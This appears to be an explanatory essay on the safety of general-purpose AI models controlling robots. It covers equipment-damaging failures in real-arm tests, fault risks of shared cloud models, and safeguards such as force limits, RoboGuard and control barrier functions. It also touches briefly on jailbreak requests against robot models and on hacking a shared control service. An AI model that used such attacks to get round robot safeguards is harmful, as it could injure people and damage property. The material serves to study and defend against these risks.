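GPT-6 Astra scored higher than every public robot policy on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues had to stop their tests of it on real arms. The model repeatedly issued commands that were unsafe or made no physical sense, and some of them damaged equipment, though nobody was hurt.

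The researchers kept records of 33 attempts from around the time they stopped, covering 12 tasks on three types of arm. These records are a selection, so they can't be used to work out how many attempts the arms survived or how often accidents happened. Only one attempt, at stacking bowls, succeeded completely, and four others earned partial credit. In many of the rest, the robot approached, grasped or carried an object without finishing the task. Zhang and colleagues had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely.

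Astra completed a full set of trials on a different pair of arms in the tests by Leet and colleagues, so the damage doesn't prove that the model is unsafe on every robot. The arms, the tasks and the software around the model all differed, and any of these could have mattered. But the accidents do show that a high score in simulation is poor evidence of safety. RoboDojo measures whether the robot achieves the goal, and a simulated gripper that hits a table needs no repair.

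Separate trials with other robots had smaller accidents. A Franka arm dropped a cup in mid-air, and a humanoid poured water from too high and spilled some. The operators also noted that the model sometimes described the right correction too late to carry it out. A slow model can detect a developing accident and still fail to prevent it, so a faster part of the system has to be able to stop the robot.

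### How sharing changes the risk

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola (2026), a researcher at MIT, argues that general-purpose models could spread robot control much faster than people expect. He compares such a model to a puppeteer. Most robots today run an onboard model that engineers have adapted to that type of machine. This slows progress, but it also means that someone has chosen to give each robot its abilities and worked hard to do it. A general-purpose model runs in the cloud and is not adapted to any particular robot. A manufacturer would only have to let it read the sensors and command the motors. This would require no new hardware and perhaps only a software update.

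Isola says that controlling a robot with a language model is slow, because the model takes time to think and the internet adds delay. He says it may also be less reliable than established robotic systems, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Robots controlled this way still perform far worse than dedicated systems, according to Isola, but he suspects that both the slowness and the reliability problem can be overcome.

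Research has moved quickly in the direction Isola describes. Dong and colleagues estimate that the share of robotics papers in which a general-purpose agent operates the robot rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 4.5% in October. Commercial use lags behind. Most early jobs on Physical Intelligence's service ran in the cloud, as Isola expects, but customers had to fine-tune a model first, and some had trouble with their network connections.

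How a robot can safely respond to a lost connection depends on its body. An arm at a table can usually hold still, but a walking robot has to keep its balance, and a wheel loader may be on a slope with a full bucket. Each robot therefore needs local software, designed for its particular body, that can bring it to a safe stop without the shared model.

Sharing a model also changes how faults are distributed. Suppose 1,000 robots each have their own controller, and each controller has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault during a year. About ten robots will be affected, and almost certainly fewer than 30. If all 1,000 use one model with the same 1% chance, most years will pass without a fault, but in one year out of a hundred every robot will have it. The average is ten robots a year in both cases. A shared fault is much harder to prepare for, because a factory can replace ten robots for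 a day but probably not all of them.

A large fleet finds rare faults sooner than a single robot. One robot running day and night would take more than a year, on average, to encounter a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours. A thousand robots would encounter it in about ten hours, and the developer could then correct the model for all of them. Copies that customers have fine-tuned are harder to correct, because changing the original model doesn't change the copies' weights. Somebody has to train and test each copy again.

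An update can also introduce a new fault. The usual precaution is to release the update to a few robots first and wait before extending it to the rest. This delays useful corrections but limits the damage from a bad update.

A deliberate attack that works against one robot may likewise work against every robot with the same model, and someone who gained control of the shared service could reach them all. Isola notes that the link between a cloud model and a robot's motors could be open to hacking even if users have to approve the connection. An attacker would have to compromise separate controllers one at a time, though each is not necessarily better protected.

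### Limits on position, movement and force

The simplest safeguard is software that checks the numbers in each command. *Inspect Robots* (2026) limits the range of each joint and the size of each movement. If a model outputs a distance in centimetres when the robot expects metres, for example, the command will be 100 times too large, and the software can refuse it. Such checks take almost no time, work with any model and don't depend on the model making good decisions.

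Range checks can't detect a movement that stays within the limits but goes to the wrong place. In simulated tests by Zhang and colleagues, for example, the software accepted only gripper heights between 0.7 and 1.565 metres. The researchers point out that this does not guarantee that a movement is safe or free of collisions. A target between those heights can still send the gripper through a tower of blocks or into the other arm.

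Even a small commanded movement can produce a large force. Many robot arms behave roughly like springs when blocked, pushing harder the further they are from their target. If an arm pushes with 5 newtons for each millimetre, a target 20 millimetres below the tabletop makes it press down with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram object. A limit of 50 millimetres per step would allow this command.

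A limit on force would catch it, if the robot can measure force or estimate it from its motors. But the right limit depends on the task. A limit low enough to protect a wine glass may prevent the robot from opening a stiff drawer, so the safeguard needs some information about what the robot is handling.

### Rules that separate software enforces

Other safeguards check what an action means. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, let a person state a rule in ordinary words and translate it into a formula that software can check. A rule against carrying a knife near a child would become:

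G ¬(k ∧ c)

Here k means "the robot is carrying a knife", c means "a child is nearby", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and G means "at all times". Before each action, the software checks whether the action would break the rule. If it would, the software removes it from the model's options and gives the reason, so that the model can plan something else. Such formulas can also express order, such as putting on oven gloves before opening the oven. The system followed its rules strictly in a simulated home and on a real robot, even when the rules were complex.

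Safety Chip relies on people to think of the rules. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which starts from a few general rules. A second language model, shielded from instructions that an attacker might write, uses information about the robot's surroundings to turn these into specific rules. Other software then compares the robot's plan with the specific rules and changes the plan where it conflicts with them. Under attacks designed to produce unsafe plans, RoboGuard reduced the share of such plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, with no loss of performance on safe plans.

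That is a large improvement against a determined attacker, though up to 25 unsafe plans in 1,000 could still get through. Both systems also depend on correct information. If the robot's cameras miss the child, c is false and the software allows the knife.

Safeguards such as Safety Chip and RoboGuard are also hard to apply to a shared action model, because they check plans made of named actions, such as "pick up the knife". Low-level commands have no such names, and software can't tell from "move 4 centimetres left" alone whether the robot is about to touch somebody. Two-part systems have an advantage here because software can check the planner's instruction before the action model carries it out, although a safe instruction can still lead to an unsafe movement.

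CORE, a 2026 system also by Ravichandran and colleagues, controls the robot's movements more directly. An image-and-text model identifies which rules apply to the scene, since a robot should move differently through a crowded corridor than through an empty one. The system marks the areas the robot must avoid, and a mathematical rule called a control barrier function adjusts its movements to keep it out of them.

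A simple version of such a rule limits how fast a robot may approach a person. Let h be the robot's distance from the person minus a required gap of 1 metre. The software lets the robot approach at a speed of at most αh, where α is a constant. If α is 0.5 per second, a robot 3 metres away may approach at 1 metre per second. At 1.5 metres it may approach at 0.25 metres per second, and at 1 metre it must stop approaching. The rule doesn't depend on which model proposed the movement, so it can protect people from many different policies, but the software must know how each body moves and how quickly it can brake.

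In simulation and on real robots, CORE did better than earlier methods that could not work out new rules as the scene changed. Its guarantees are probabilistic because it has to allow for errors in perception, and they don't cover dangers that the image-and-text model fails to recognise. Keeping a safe distance is also of little use when a robot is handing someone a cup, because the danger lies in how it grips and when it lets go.

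### DeepMind's safety tests

DeepMind has developed several tests of whether a model recognises danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents one that covers common-sense facts, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. A second, ASIMOV-Agentic, is for the two-part design. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests, among other things, whether the reasoning model refuses an unsafe command from the action model.

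In November, DeepMind added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. 凤凰网科技 points out that the 99.5% score is for Argon, not for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms at Mercedes-Benz.

The drop from 18% to 0.5% is substantial, but an attacker can keep trying. If each request had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 requests would give a 63% chance of at least one success. A service that many robots share can reduce this risk by watching for repeated attempts, which is harder for a robot that works offline.

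These tests also leave out most of what went wrong with Astra. Zhang and colleagues had given it ordinary tasks, such as stacking bowls, that it had no reason to refuse. A model can correctly identify a hot cup as dangerous and still knock it over. Testing for such accidents requires counting collisions, excessive forces and dropped objects during real work, and comparing the counts between models.

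Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2 stops the robot when somebody comes close and lets it continue once the area is empty. But *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes this feature in the Gemini Robotics models, warns that it is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A factory that lets people walk near such a robot therefore still needs separate, certified sensors that can stop it regardless of the model's output.
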